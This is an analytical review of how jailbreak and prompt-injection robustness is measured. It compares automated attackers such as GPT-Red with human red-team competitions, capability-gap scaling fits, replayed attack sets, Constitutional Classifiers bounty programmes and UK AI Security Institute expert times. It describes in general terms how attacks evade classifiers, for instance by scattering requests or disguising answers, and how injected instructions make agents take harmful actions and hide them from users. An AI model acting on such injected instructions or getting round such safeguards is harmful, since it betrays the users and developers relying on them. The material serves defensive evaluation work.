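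This calculation is limited because the 32 combinations share four models and seven defences, so they are not independent. Many of the search rates are also close to 100%, which compresses the differences between the weakest combinations, much as a floor effect does for the strongest.

### The prize competition

Nasr and colleagues also tested the agent defences against human attackers, in an online competition with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes. The top scorer won 8,000 dollars, and the shortest successful attack on each of the 40 challenges earned 200 dollars. Participants wrote text for the agent to encounter while it worked, and could watch its reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not say which challenges had a defence.

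People and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each a pairing of a task, a model and a defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant to attempt all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two participants to attempt all 29 | below 69% |

In the 100% figure, a scenario counts as beaten if any participant beat it. Usually several hundred people could attempt each scenario, while the program had one run at each. Nasr and colleagues found that the program's results varied a great deal between runs and expected repeated runs to help. If every run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would beat 97% of them. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the true gain would be smaller, but comparing 100% with 69% is still mostly comparing many attackers with a single attacker.

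Comparing the program with individual participants is fairer, and it almost eliminates the human lead. The best participant beat about two more scenarios than the program did. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and they didn't spend equal effort on each.

The human attackers were also working under a stricter rule. They scored points only if the agent completed both its user's task and the attacker's, and they lost points for long attacks. The program only had to get the attacker's task done. The researchers compared the two on the attacker's task alone, but the people had still been aiming for the harder goal, which probably lowered their results somewhat.

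The success rates for individual submissions are much harder to interpret. The organisers ran each challenge with and without its defence, on several models. In 17 of the 30 published pairs, a larger share of submissions succeeded when the defence was on. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. The defences may have made some models more vulnerable, but the participants' behaviour is a more likely explanation. Participants who had found a working attack had good reason to resubmit shorter versions of it, and each version that worked raised the success rate. A human success rate per attempt can therefore be a poor standard for testing a proxy, even when the attackers are capable.

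### Programs that beat people

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts on 30 language-model challenges at Crucible, a practice site for AI hacking run by the company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But users chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% did. People who can write an attack script are likely to be better attackers in other ways, so some of the difference probably reflects the users' skill. The automated attacks were also partly human work, since a person had decided what the script should try. The paper recommends that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out.

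OpenAI reported a much larger gap. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained specifically to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. It trained against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used computation on a scale similar to OpenAI's largest training runs of this type.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

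GPT-Red had more information than a typical human attacker. It could try attacks on the target before submitting one, and in this kind of set-up it receives the target's word probabilities, a full record of the target's actions, and comments from judges. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack, and better once it could query the target. Part of the 71-point difference therefore comes from access to the target and practice on it. OpenAI doesn't say how many people tried each scenario or how long they spent, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test.

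The human figure of 13% is far below the 100% in the competition run by Nasr's team. The models and scenarios were different, and the way of counting people may have been too. Human red teamers' results vary between studies, so a program that beats one group may lose to another.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red developed attacks in a simulation, then used them to make the machine cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an expensive new product to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one system and had no human comparison, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live product.

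### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Most automated measurements of current models have no human results to compare them with. A large example is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first published in June 2026 with two Anthropic models and later extended to a third. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A small open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, each a language model from a different company, called it harmful.

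| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The tree search, which tries several rewordings and develops the promising ones, succeeded 50 times as often as the fixed disguises against Opus 4.8 and about 125 times as often against Fable 5. The fixed disguises' results alone would suggest that jailbreaks of both models had practically ended.

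The last row changes the comparison between those two models. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the prompts in the persuasion and tree-search attacks, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. The rest were empty replies, which count as safe. Among answered prompts, the tree search succeeded almost equally often against both models. If the empty replies come from a safeguard that also stops people, Fable 5's lower overall rate reflects real protection. If people can avoid the empty replies by rephrasing the request, the two models may be about equally hard for them to break.

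Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models however many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two depends on that number. With the persuasion and tree-search attacks combined, Opus 4.8 looks weakest if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 looks weakest if three or more are required. Franco also had to use a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's rates may partly reflect a better attacker.

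Franco observes that most successes came in the first one or two steps of the search and infers that further steps gain an attacker little. That inference holds for this attacker, a model much smaller than its targets. The search attack Nasr's team built also stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries in most cases, but people then broke scenarios it had missed. A success rate that levels off may only mean that the program can't find the remaining attacks.

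### From a low automated score to a human attack

A successful automated attack is direct evidence that people can succeed too, since anyone with the same access can copy it. An unsuccessful one is much weaker evidence that people will fail. The search attack failed in nine of the 29 shared scenarios, and participants broke all nine. If those nine were a random sample of the program's failures, the 95% interval for the share that a crowd of this size could break would be 66% to 100%. The program was strong and adaptive, with up to 800 queries per scenario, so a failure by a static set of attacks should reassure a developer even less. But the interval applies to several hundred people competing for prizes, and a single attacker would break fewer scenarios.

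A low score is even weaker evidence of robustness if the developer trained the model against the same attacker. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own messages. The announcement doesn't include a success rate for human attacks on the new model. In *IH-Challenge*, people still beat the retrained model despite its perfect score on a static set.

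A low score from a strong attacker that played no part in the training would be better evidence, provided that the attacker can break nearly everything people can. The GPT-Red comparison could test this if it showed how many of the scenarios that people broke GPT-Red also broke. The success rates alone, 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people, add up to less than 100%, so GPT-Red may have broken every scenario that people did, or none of them.

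## Capability scores and public attack competitions

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it answers exam questions, writes code and solves mathematical problems. If these scores also predicted how hard the model is to break, a developer could estimate robustness without attacking the model. Higher scores could mean that a model is either harder or easier to break. A more capable model is better at working out what a user intends and at following its developer's rules. But it may also decode a disguised request that would only confuse a weaker model, and its answers are more useful to an attacker who succeeds.

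Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues proposed that an attack's success depends on the difference in capability between attacker and target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, they tested this with language models in both roles. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, on which random guessing scores about 11%.

### The capability gap

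The attackers were 22 open models. The researchers first retrained each one on about 1,500 harmful examples so it wouldn't refuse to take part. This changed its MMLU-Pro score by at most four points. The 29 targets were the same models with their safety training intact, plus seven closed commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. An attacker could use up to four published methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. For each of the more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, the researchers kept the best method's success rate.

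More capable attackers succeeded more often. The rank correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success rate was above 0.88 according to the paper's introduction and above 0.84 according to its results. For PAIR alone it was 0.67, and it fell to 0.62 on a second collection of harmful requests. Scores in subjects such as psychology and health correlated more strongly with attack success than scores in science and engineering did, possibly because persuasion helps an attacker.

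For a single target, Panfilov and colleagues modelled success as an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the capability gap. If $a$ is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the model is

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=k\,\delta+b.$$

The slope $k$ sets how quickly the success rate rises with the capability gap, and the intercept $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median curve has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. It excludes four early Llama models, which were far more robust than expected from their exam scores.

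If an attacker scores 0.60 and its target, Llama 3.1 8B, scores 0.41, the gap is $0.405-(-0.364)=0.769$. The right-hand side is then $1.73\times0.769-0.79=0.54$, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 63%. Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.59, so the same attacker's gap is only 0.04 and its predicted success rate is 33%.

The researchers also published a separate slope and intercept for most of the targets. On these individual curves, the same attacker has a predicted success rate of 67% against Llama 3.1 8B and 83% against Llama 3.1 70B. This makes the larger model the easier of the two to break, although it is much harder to break according to the general curve.

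This can happen because each separate fit holds the target constant and varies the attacker. The target's exam score only shifts the whole curve sideways, so the fits are good evidence about attackers but almost no evidence about whether capability protects a target. Capability would protect targets reliably if they all had similar intercepts, but the intercepts differ so much that, for an attacker exactly as capable as its target, the separate curves predict success rates from 2% (Llama 2 7B) to 95% (Qwen2.5 32B).

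The evidence that capability protects targets comes from comparing the highest success rate any attacker achieved against each target. This rate fell as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose, and the fitted curve explained 83% of the variation after the researchers removed the four Llama models. The rate fell steeply only once targets outscored the strongest attacker, which scored about 0.62. All the targets well above that level were closed commercial models, so their developers' safety training could have caused the fall as easily as their capability.

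### A forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues extended the general curve to people by assuming that a human red teamer would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. No person attacked the models in the study, and the researchers did not fit the curve to live human attacks from elsewhere. The middle column below shows the results of their formula for four possible targets. The last column shows the results using the median slope (1.45) and intercept (1.23) of the 23 separate curves that remain after excluding the four early Llama models.

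| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Human success, published forecast curve | Human success, medians of the separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 22% |

Both columns must fall because the formula has a fixed attacker and a positive slope. But for a target that scores 0.95, one version predicts that people will succeed one time in ten, and the other predicts that they will succeed slightly more than half the time. The separate curves also fit worst for the models that matter most to the forecast. They explain around 80% of the variation in success rates for most of the Qwen models, but only 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for o3.

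Placing people on the exam's scale is questionable. Few red teamers could score 0.898 across law, physics and medicine, and nothing suggests that those who could would be the best attackers. People also apply what they learn from one request to the next, and the researchers acknowledge that their four attack methods do not. Special training can improve an attacker without raising its exam score, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-Red. A person who uses a language model to write attacks also becomes more capable whenever a better model comes out, so the assumption that a human attacker's capability is fixed may soon be unrealistic.

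The finding about attackers is better supported, and it seems to hold for prompt injection too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that every target model it tested became markedly less resistant as the attacking model became more capable.

### Two competitions with live attackers

Public competitions provide the largest body of data on how well human attackers do against models of different capability. Gray Swan, the company that made the CYGNET defence, ran two of them on its website with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. The success rates in the last row are calculated from the totals.

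| | Agent competition, spring 2025 | Prompt-injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | 171,800 dollars | 40,000 dollars |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the first competition, participants tried to make AI agents break the rules they had been given, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. They got every model to commit every type of violation at least once.

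Zou and colleagues found "limited correlation" between a model's robustness and its size, its capability, or the amount of computation it spent on reasoning. They acknowledge some negative correlation between capability and attack success, but point to pairs of models that don't fit it. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two had similar capabilities. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to break. The plot behind this conclusion uses recorded attacks that they replayed against each model, not the success rates from the live competition.

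The second competition tested only prompt injection, against agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues compared these live rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was -0.31 (p = 0.3), which they call weak. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. They conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its raw capability does.

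Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, with attacks succeeding on 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The comparison is slightly confounded because Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on and the other two ran with it off. It also covers only three models, and under automated attack the more capable of the two Llama 3.1 models was less robust.

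### How far the results conflict

Roughly the same crowd attacked every model in the competitions, so the results are evidence only about whether more capable targets are harder to break. They can't contradict the finding that better attackers succeed more often, which is the best-supported part of the capability-gap model.

The formula predicts a negative correlation, and Dziemian and colleagues found one of -0.31. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about -0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect and no effect. A study would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of -0.31, according to the sample-size formula for correlations.

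The capability-gap model would itself lead one to expect a weak correlation here. Suppose, for illustration, that the 13 models had MMLU-Pro scores between 0.80 and 0.90, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale that the formula uses. Differences in capability would then give the predicted log-odds of success a standard deviation of about 0.41. The 23 intercepts, which account for everything about a target except its exam score, have a standard deviation of about 1.13. If intercept and capability are unrelated, the expected correlation between capability and the log-odds of success is

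$$\frac{-0.41}{\sqrt{0.41^2+1.13^2}}=-0.34.$$

This figure is so close to the observed one partly by luck, since a wider range of scores would have given a stronger correlation. But the match shows that the data from the two studies are compatible. The competition results do contradict the stronger claim by Panfilov and colleagues that the capability gap *governs* success, because among models of similar capability, differences in training can easily matter more than the gap.

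The studies also tested different kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker asks for something plainly harmful, and a capable model may be better at recognising that. In the prompt-injection scenarios, the harmful action resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read. Recognising harm helps less there, because the action would be fine if the user had asked for it.

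Size is no better a guide to robustness than capability, judging by a comparison of three open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 1,500 conversations written by people, about half of them attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Averaged over 15 kinds of harm, GPT-OSS-120B declined or redirected 84% of the harmful requests, Reflection's own Beam (about 500 billion parameters) 89% and Inkling 1T 79%. Going by their names, GPT-OSS-120B and Inkling 1T have 120 billion and a trillion parameters, so the largest of the three models complied most often. Reflection had used the same test to look for safety problems while training Beam, which gives Beam an advantage but doesn't affect the order of the other two. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the writers couldn't adapt to a model's replies.

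### What success per attempt leaves out

Participants in both competitions chose which models to attack and for how long. In the prompt-injection competition, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. The attack success rate against a model therefore depends heavily on which of these 50 people worked on it. One participant found a template that needed only small changes between scenarios, and the researchers counted 63 near-identical successes with it across 21 scenarios and nine models. Cumulative successes against some models rose abruptly once someone had found an attack like this.

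The organisers hid the models' names, randomly and differently for each participant, so that reputation couldn't influence participants' choice of model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the differences in success rate reflect the models and not the attention they received. This inference is reasonable for large differences, such as the one between 0.5% and 8.5%, but weaker for small ones, because the number of attackers measures neither their skill nor the time they spent.

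Because a few people dominate the results, the published margins of error are also too small. Attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would be right if the attempts were independent. But when one person repeats a working attack a hundred times, the successes provide far less information than a hundred independent ones would, and the success rate in another competition with different top attackers could easily fall well outside the interval.

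Differences in timing and in the mix of attacks could also distort the comparison. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of cases in that competition and direct conversation in 5.7%, so a model would look weaker if its attackers used hidden instructions more often. These rates and the published overall average of 12.7% are much higher than the 3.4% in the table above, at least partly because the researchers divided by user sessions rather than attempts.

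The definition of success also affects the size of the differences between models. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often overall against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. But Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus in between 1 and 3%, so Gemini did so 5 to 16 times as often. The rest of the gap arose because Gemini's final reply also met the other criteria, such as concealing the attack, in about 53% of those cases, compared with 24% for Opus. A company that worries about the action itself, whether or not the user notices, would want to compare the rates of harmful action. Participants also saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and a success that nobody submitted counted as a failure.

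Even a perfectly measured success rate per attempt would not give the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. If each attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual attempts did not fit that assumption. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus in 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario if they divided their effort evenly. Of these scenarios, 24 remained unbroken, whereas a uniform 0.5% chance would have left about seven.

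The successes were thus concentrated in 13 scenarios, either because those were easier or because people kept returning to them once they had an attack that worked. An attacker who can choose the scenario would do much better than the 0.5% success rate per attempt suggests, but breaking one of the other 24 might take a very long time. Attackers broke every scenario for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, so the share of scenarios broken gives the same broad picture as the success rate, though it depends on how many people tried each scenario.

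Following each participant's attempts at each scenario up to the first success, and treating those who gave up as censored, would give a closer estimate of what a determined attacker could do. The estimate would still be for an attacker with unusual advantages, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, which a stranger sending a malicious email would have to guess. But participants could inject only one piece of text and couldn't follow it up once the agent had replied.

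### Turning competition attacks into a static set

Few developers can hire hundreds of attackers for each new model, so both research teams turned their records into static attack sets. Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and took up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. With one attack per scenario, the 19 models they tested broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks per combination, which gave 2,679. They replayed each attack once against the 13 competition models and two others.

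| Model | Success per attempt, live | Success of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 (reasoning mode) | 4.8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The replayed rates are higher because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. These three models are in the same order in both columns, and Dziemian and colleagues report that the main trends from the live competition persist. Some agreement between the columns is inevitable, because the set contains the attacks that had beaten each model live. But in the replay, Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were both weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin.

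Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, because participants had found so few. On replay, at least half of those 44 worked again, accounting for 22 or more of the model's roughly 67 failures. Less than 2% of the set therefore caused at least about a third of its failures. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would have been at most about 1.7%.

A model that was not in the competition has no attacks in the set that were developed against it, so it looks more robust than it would have as a participant. In the replay, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 344 of the attacks had been developed against the older model. If all 344 had worked again, its rate on the remaining attacks would still be 37%, so they can't explain most of the improvement. If the difference between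 the two models had been smaller, it would be impossible to tell whether the newer one was more robust.

The mix of sources matters even when no model is tested on attacks found on it, because how often an attack works on other models depends on which model it was found on. None of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A tester who used only the attacks found on Qwen would conclude that Opus was unbreakable, but with only the attacks found on Opus, the same tester would see it fail at least half the time and might rank it below models that were many times easier to break in the competition. Using the full set gives a result between these two, but more of its attacks come from weaker models because they had more successes to sample from.

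The part of the set that Dziemian and colleagues released to the public is the most heavily selected. It consists of 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL but failed on all the closed models. Withholding the others makes misuse harder, but anyone who runs the public attacks on those closed models will find almost no successes, because the researchers removed every attack that had worked on any of them.

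A simple remedy is to leave out attacks that came from the model under test, and preferably those from its relatives, since Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Reporting the success rate separately for each source would show whether a low score comes from attacks on strong models or only from easy ones. Repeating each attack several times would also help, because many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten.

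Reweighting cannot correct for training on the attacks. Gray Swan gave the participating developers the successful attacks on their own models and on the open models. A developer that trains its next model on these attacks may fix the underlying weakness, or may only train it to recognise a few thousand texts. Replaying the same attacks gives a low success rate in both cases. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their leaderboard private partly for this reason, but the developers most likely to appear on such leaderboards are those that sponsor the competitions.

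### New rounds and paired tests

New attacks from new people are the more reliable test of whether a model has improved. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. Success rates from different rounds won't be directly comparable, because the scenarios, the participants and their experience will change as well as the models. The organisers could include a few older models in every round as a common reference. If the success rate fell from 2% on a developer's old model to 1% on its new one, that would be little evidence that the new model was more robust if the rates on the reference models had also halved.

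Developers' reports could also help to test automated attacks against human ones. Reflection's safety evaluations of Beam include one with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and another based on the prompt-injection arena. If such a report gives both scores for the same models, readers can check whether the scores rank the models in the same order. If the arena score comes from replayed attacks rather than live ones, the check compares one proxy with another, and both would miss whatever a person would have tried next. Agreement across only a few models is also weak evidence, because two unrelated scores would rank three models in the same order one time in six.

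## Hours of expert effort to break a safeguarded system

In the prompt-injection competition, people made about 200 attempts for every success against Claude Opus 4.5, but that figure doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need. For the best-protected language models, developers and government testers often report attack results as hours of expert effort. These systems usually combine a trained model with *classifiers*, separate programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block whatever they identify as dangerous. An attacker has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own refusals.

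### Universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a *universal jailbreak* as a prompting method that reliably gets past a system's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons, and draws out detailed, specific answers. The paper focuses on these methods because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert can't tell which answers are wrong. Its simplified model assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works on nearly every step.

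The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked its testers to find a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a method that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. His objection is reasonable for harms that need only one good answer. The time testers take to find a universal jailbreak measures protection against long projects, and a system can do well on this measure while still answering individual harmful questions.

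### Constitutional Classifiers in three tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"). One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the safeguarded model writes it and can stop it partway through. Sharma and colleagues tested the method with a computer program and a paid bounty scheme, and Anthropic later ran a public challenge.

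| Test | Version | Attackers and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated prompts | Updated | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 86% succeeded without classifiers, 4.4% with them |
| Bounty programme | Prototype | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge | Chemical-weapons demonstration | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

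In the bounty programme, participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to 15,000 dollars for a method of getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues analysed 85 reports. Nine contained qualifying answers to more than six questions, but none to all ten. When an answer needed as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained answers to more than five.

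The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it too cautious to release. The test with automated prompts used an updated version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The 4.4% result is therefore for a different system from the one that went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak.

The public challenge is a closer match for the automated test, since both concerned chemical weapons, although Anthropic doesn't say the systems were identical. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last question.

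### What the automated score predicted

A success rate of 4.4% per prompt is compatible with almost any amount of human effort. If each method has an independent 4.4% chance on each of the eight questions, the chance that it works on all of them is $0.044^8$, about one in 70 billion, and almost certainly nobody would have won the challenge. If 4.4% of methods instead work on every question and the rest on none, an attacker would need to try about 23 methods on average. Sharma and colleagues report that no way of disguising requests got answers to all ten questions in the automated test, which rules out the second case for the methods they tried. But people can combine and adjust methods until one works.

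The score did indicate a large improvement, with the classifiers cutting successful attacks by a factor of about 20. When a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme were replayed, the success rate was about 14% against the model alone and 0.5% with the prototype's two classifiers, a factor of 28. The success rate against the model alone differed by a factor of six between the two sets of prompts, but the classifiers reduced it by roughly similar factors in both.

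Neither the bounty programme nor the public challenge included an unguarded model, so it is unknown whether human attackers would also need 20 times as long. A developer with only the automated score could have expected the classifiers to help but couldn't have predicted a universal jailbreak on the sixth or seventh day.

### The successor system

By 2026 red teamers had found universal jailbreaks for a later implementation of the same two-classifier design. Some attacks scattered a request across harmless-looking text, and others disguised the answer so that a classifier reading only the answer didn't recognise it as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. They then built two versions that need less compute. The second also uses signals from inside the protected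 model and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Bounty participants tried to get all four systems to answer eight target questions. Below, a "serious" method is one that got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and a universal method is one that got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious methods | Of these, universal | Reported time to find |
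|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (serious) |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (serious) |

Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by serious methods found per thousand attempts. This rate fell from 0.019 for the previous generation to 0.005 for the final version, which they call the most robust of the four. But the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak and every attempt were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one serious method in the final version. The questions and rewards also changed between programmes.

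Ranking the systems by discovery time gives a different order from ranking them by their rate of serious methods. The combined classifier and the two-stage version had almost the same rate, but people found the serious methods against the two-stage version sooner on average. Discovery times also have the same censoring problem, since they cover only the people who succeeded. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 attempts on the previous generation would have taken 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours of combined work for each of the four universal jailbreaks. The average of 27 hours is the right order of magnitude for how long a successful attacker worked, but the total effort the developer needed to learn of one weakness was closer to 1,500 hours.

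The two-stage version provides the clearest comparison between a crowd and experts. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert result for the final version, so its clean record could also be because bounty participants missed jailbreaks that experts would find.

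### Times from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards with its own experts, often in cooperation with the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The report's best-known figures compare two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

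Progress has been uneven. The institute reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and that the same model could be much easier to break on topics other than biology. Models with downloadable parameters were quick to break because an attacker can remove their trained refusals and switch off any separate filter.

The institute also found that more capable models aren't reliably better protected. Plotting robustness against scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, gave an $R^2$ of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was about 0.31 in size, similar to the one in the later prompt-injection competition. The robustness scores came from attacks collected in the 2025 agent competition, not from the institute's expert times, so the figure isn't independent of the competition results and is weak evidence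 about classifiers. More broadly, the institute judges that protection depends mostly on how much a developer invests in it. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker filter cannot read.

In the institute's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The 2025 system took slightly longer to break, at seven hours, but that time was for biology rather than cyber attacks, so the two times don't show a decline.

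### The bound from no successes

Suppose that every hour of attack has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If the rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

No success in 3,000 hours therefore gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The bound is one per 1,580 hours using the bounty programme's mean estimate of 4,720 hours, and one per 580 using the 1,736 hours on the successor system. Even taken at face value, these bounds aren't very reassuring, because at one per 1,000 hours, 100 people working ten hours each would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

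The public challenge suggests how the bound can fail. No one had passed all eight levels by the end of the fifth day. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,640 hours by then, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 1.1 successes per 1,000 hours. Four people passed in the remaining 1,060 hours or so, a rate more than three times that bound. If the success rate and effort had been constant, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%.

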